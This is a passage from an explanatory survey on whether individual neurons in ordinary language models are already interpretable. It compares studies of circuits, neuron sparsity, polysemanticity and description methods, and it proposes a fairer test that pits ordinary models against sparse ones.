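The test was demanding because the model was not tuned to follow instructions and the team judged its answers by searching for keywords. Basu and colleagues also described the concept library as medical, but it covers general text, so it may lack the concepts the task needs. They replaced the concepts' activations directly, whereas Guide Labs' tests added directions in several earlier layers. Still, the result shows that changing a concept may not reliably correct the model's decisions, even when the concept has a clear name and its effect on each token is calculated exactly.

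## Whether ordinary neurons are already interpretable (2026)

The benefit of competition is the gain in interpretability over an ordinary model. In 2022, raters judged only about 35% of ordinary units interpretable, which left plenty of room for improvement. In 2026, several groups argued that most units in ordinary language models are already interpretable if researchers use the right tools. If they are right, competition can improve interpretability much less, and the gain may not justify even a small loss of ability.

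### Small circuits in ordinary models

Earlier comparisons with SAEs put ordinary units at a disadvantage by using an MLP's output, W₂a + b₂, which has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units' activations, a. They studied subject–verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which should, for example, prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". To form each circuit, they kept the hidden units or output entries with the highest estimated influence on this preference and fixed the rest at their average values. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries.

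SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller until the team switched to a better way of estimating influence. About 200 hidden units then reproduced the preference almost perfectly, so the circuits of hidden units were about as sparse as the SAE circuits.

The team also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential units, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" unit could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

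A small circuit shows that few units matter for a task, but each of those units could do something unrelated on other text. The researchers also chose these tasks by hand. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of units without choosing tasks first. They recorded the five most influential units in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, and grouped units that appeared together unusually often. They then tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially, but removing nearly all the other MLP units in the same layers did not.

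One group of six units, spread across six layers, favours words that start with a vowel after "an". The researchers kept only these six and four others that rank among the most influential units on more than 20% of all prompts. This largely preserved the predictions, even though the six layers have 86,016 units in total. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the others compensated, so testing units one at a time would have missed what they do.

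Groups of at most 128 units explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that explained at least 12 layers. The method can miss groups, so finding none on the other 90% of prompts doesn't prove that the units are tangled. But the result is far from showing that small groups of units explain most of what the model does.

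### One main job per unit

A much stronger claim came in October 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire published Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay. It counts the positive and negative activations of a unit separately, as two poles. This makes sense for recent language models, most of which use gated MLPs. Each unit in a gated MLP computes two pre-activations, g and u, and its activation is

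a = g × sigmoid(g) × u

If g is 4, the activation is 7.9 when u is 2 and −7.9 when u is −2. If g is −4, the activation is close to zero for both values of u. The units don't compete, because each unit's g and u depend only on its own weights and the layer's input.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Results were similar in mixture-of-experts models and in models with trillions of parameters.

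Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a unit grows by adding things related to what it already detects. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then added "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might think it combined unrelated things. Under superposition, by contrast, features share a unit because they rarely interfere, so someone who knows one of them can infer almost nothing about the others.

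The difference matters because a unit with related meanings is easier to understand than one with an arbitrary mixture. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two meanings, so finding a link afterwards is weak evidence that they are related. Watching the unit acquire its meanings during training, as Cammarata did, is better evidence, and predicting its next meaning before it appears would be better still.

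### Another look at the classic examples

Some of the best-known evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog units. They assumed that later units recovered the car feature from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later unit does this, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

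Gurnee and colleagues showed that a researcher can identify the phrase "social security" from the summed activations of three units in a language model, but later layers might not use that sum.

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's units easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely interpretable. The smaller ones had units for broader concepts, such as one unit for many kinds of car, instead of units that mixed unrelated things.

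These results suggest that a shortage of units needn't produce arbitrary mixtures, and that architectural changes other than competition can make units much more interpretable. But they are one researcher's assessment, and blinded ratings would make them more convincing. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained the activations of AlexNet more completely than its units did, and were easier to understand. AlexNet is an image network from 2012, so this doesn't contradict the claim that newer designs have more interpretable units.

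### What happens without the weak activations

The main weakness of the 2022 ratings was that they ignored weak activations without testing whether the model used them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) addressed this in Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They applied a k-winners rule to the already trained model, keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 units in each layer's selected experts for each token and setting the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%.

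The loss rose by 2.9%, which the team calls modest. Under the illustrative scaling law given earlier, that is equivalent to making the model about 30% smaller. The model had not been trained with the rule, so further training might recover some of the difference. Still, the weak activations evidently carry some useful information.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier units activate each unit and which later ones use its output. They found that most units have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest. Some units were genuinely polysemantic, usually with only a few roles.

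AI agents then ran experiments on units and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A model used the description to predict whether the unit would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the unit's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the unit recovered 73% of the restorable damage from switching it off.
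- **Writing.** A model wrote text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation and writing are the more demanding tests. Detection against random text has the same weakness as OpenAI's 2023 scores, because random passages rarely show that a description is too broad.

### Judging a unit by what it adds

A unit can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect, because it always adds the same direction to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore examined what units add as well as what activates them. Their study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, was carried out through the Anthropic Fellows Program.

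One unit in a version of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for inputs that have little in common. It does so when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and also when the answer is the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This is evidence against one kind of sharing that Bricken and colleagues predicted, in which a unit serves two contexts by making the next token in each more likely. Such a unit should add two unrelated concepts at once. But the measure doesn't show that each unit responds to only one kind of input. For example, someone who used the "John" unit to detect discussion of password cracking would get false positives on Bible passages.

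Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many units, but that those units generally represent concepts related to the fact. So information can be spread over many units and still be readable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) selected units for practical tasks. The units generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Ordinary units can therefore be useful for safety work without changing how the model is trained.

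### More units per token in larger models

The Goodfire sparsity figure came from one model, so inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study measured how many units each model had to keep per token, across all layers, for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, this number rose with model size, but as a share of the model's units it fell.

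| Family | Parameters | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of units grew 36-fold.

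The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept also excludes the model's shared expert, which runs for every token and which they did not restrict. If it is included, they kept about 18% of the active units. When all the units were ranked together, inneratom-ai found that 12% was enough.

A larger model may have a higher count because it takes more things into account, with a readable unit for each, so a higher count doesn't mean that the units have more meanings. But a higher count does make a complete explanation of a prediction longer, and nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token. The main TopK model of Korznikov and colleagues has at most 40 active MLP units per token, but it only has to predict simple children's stories.

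### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends on how a researcher treats weak activations and related meanings. Cammarata acknowledges this and gives the example of a unit that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. One rater might count these as one meaning and another as several. Cammarata says that a single score is only a rough guide, and that the reason several things share a unit matters more.

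That is reasonable for studying how networks learn. But the threshold matters a lot when comparing two architectures, because a loose one could give both high scores and hide a real difference.

Other researchers still describe units as widely polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a unit's activations into several meanings and describes each one. In three open language models, its descriptions predicted activations better than descriptions written in a single pass. But a longer description can fit better even if all its parts are related, so this result doesn't settle the disagreement.

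How interpretable a unit looks also depends on the text used to test it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly, so descriptions need to hold up on unusual text. It suggests testing them on nonsense, system prompts, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A unit that looks simple on ordinary web pages might respond to something else in such text. Shilov and colleagues likewise found that their groups depended on the data they used.

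inneratom-ai has invited Goodfire to respond to its criticisms, and plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim directly.

### How much has changed since 2022

The 35% and 90% figures measure different things, so the increase doesn't mean that units became two and a half times as interpretable.

| Study | Units tested | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters | Units for which one rule explains at least 80% of the strongest activations | About 35% |
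| Bricken and colleagues | A one-layer model | How well a rater's interpretation fits the whole activation range | Median of 0 out of 14 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job, allowing related offshoots | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Accuracy of descriptions against random text | 95% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Llama 3.1 8B and other open models | Cases in which a unit adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

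Counting poles instead of units can by itself give a higher share of clean results. A unit that fires positively on French and negatively on sport has two meanings, but each of its poles is clean, with only one meaning. Counting poles separately is reasonable because later layers can tell them apart by sign, but the 2022 study had no equivalent. If 90% of poles were clean, and the two poles of a unit were independent, both poles would be clean in only 81% of units.

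Tools have clearly contributed. The raters in 2022 had a minute or two and about 20 passages, while the agents in 2026 could run experiments. Arora and colleagues found a 100-fold reduction in circuit size by measuring a different part of the same model.

Better architecture has contributed too, at least in image networks. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers were still messy. The tools were the same as for the improved version, so they can't explain the difference. For language models, the published percentages don't separate the effect of better models from that of better tools. Testing a 2022 model with 2026 tools would help separate them.

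In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, however, descriptions of ordinary units in small models were right only 57–67% of the time. GPT-4o mini wrote those descriptions from example passages, without running experiments. The models also had five layers and used ReLU units, so it is unclear whether the low scores came from the models or the descriptions.

### Whether ordinary training already does the work of competition

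Ordinary training concentrates much of a model's activity in relatively few units. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. If each input consists of a few distinct causes and activations can't be negative, the best code gives each cause its own unit, or spreads the causes over several units when there are too few. The theorem doesn't directly cover gated units, whose activations can be negative, and nobody knows how many causes language has.

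Ordinary models are also much less sparse than models built for sparsity. The ordinary Gemma 3 models needed 21.5–37.9% of their units per token, whereas Spark Transformer, with 8% of its units active, performed almost as well as its ordinary counterpart, and the main TopK model uses 0.1%. The lowest share in the Goodfire work came from a mixture-of-experts model, where experts already compete. In two other models of this type, much of the units' apparent selectivity came from the router. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may also help by letting an MLP hold more features without becoming less sparse.

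### A fair test

The models that Korznikov and colleagues trained would be a good place to start, because they include an ordinary model and a TopK model with the same loss. When GPT-4o mini described the units, the TopK units scored 0.866 and the ordinary units 0.605. Goodfire's agents could describe the units of both models, with equal time and computing budgets. If the ordinary units then scored 0.85 and the TopK units 0.90, most of the apparent benefit of competition would have come from weak tools.

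The test would have to be harder than telling active passages from random ones, because both models could score about 95% on that test whatever their units represent. The inactive passages should include near misses, such as mentions of other US states for a unit that fires on "Colorado". These would also help reveal absorption. The active passages should come from the whole activation range and from several kinds of text, including unusual ones.

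Random baselines are necessary too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. Agents that can produce a plausible explanation for almost any unit would be especially prone to this error, so they should also describe units from untrained networks, without knowing which units are from trained networks and which are not.

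Experiments on small models trained on children's stories can't settle the question for large models. A larger test would train ordinary, TopK and mixture-of-experts models on the same web text and compare them at equal loss and at equal training compute. It would also set weak activations to zero in each model and count how many units each prediction depends on. Competition could still be worthwhile even if ordinary units are just as easy to describe, because an explanation with 40 units is much easier to check than one with thousands.
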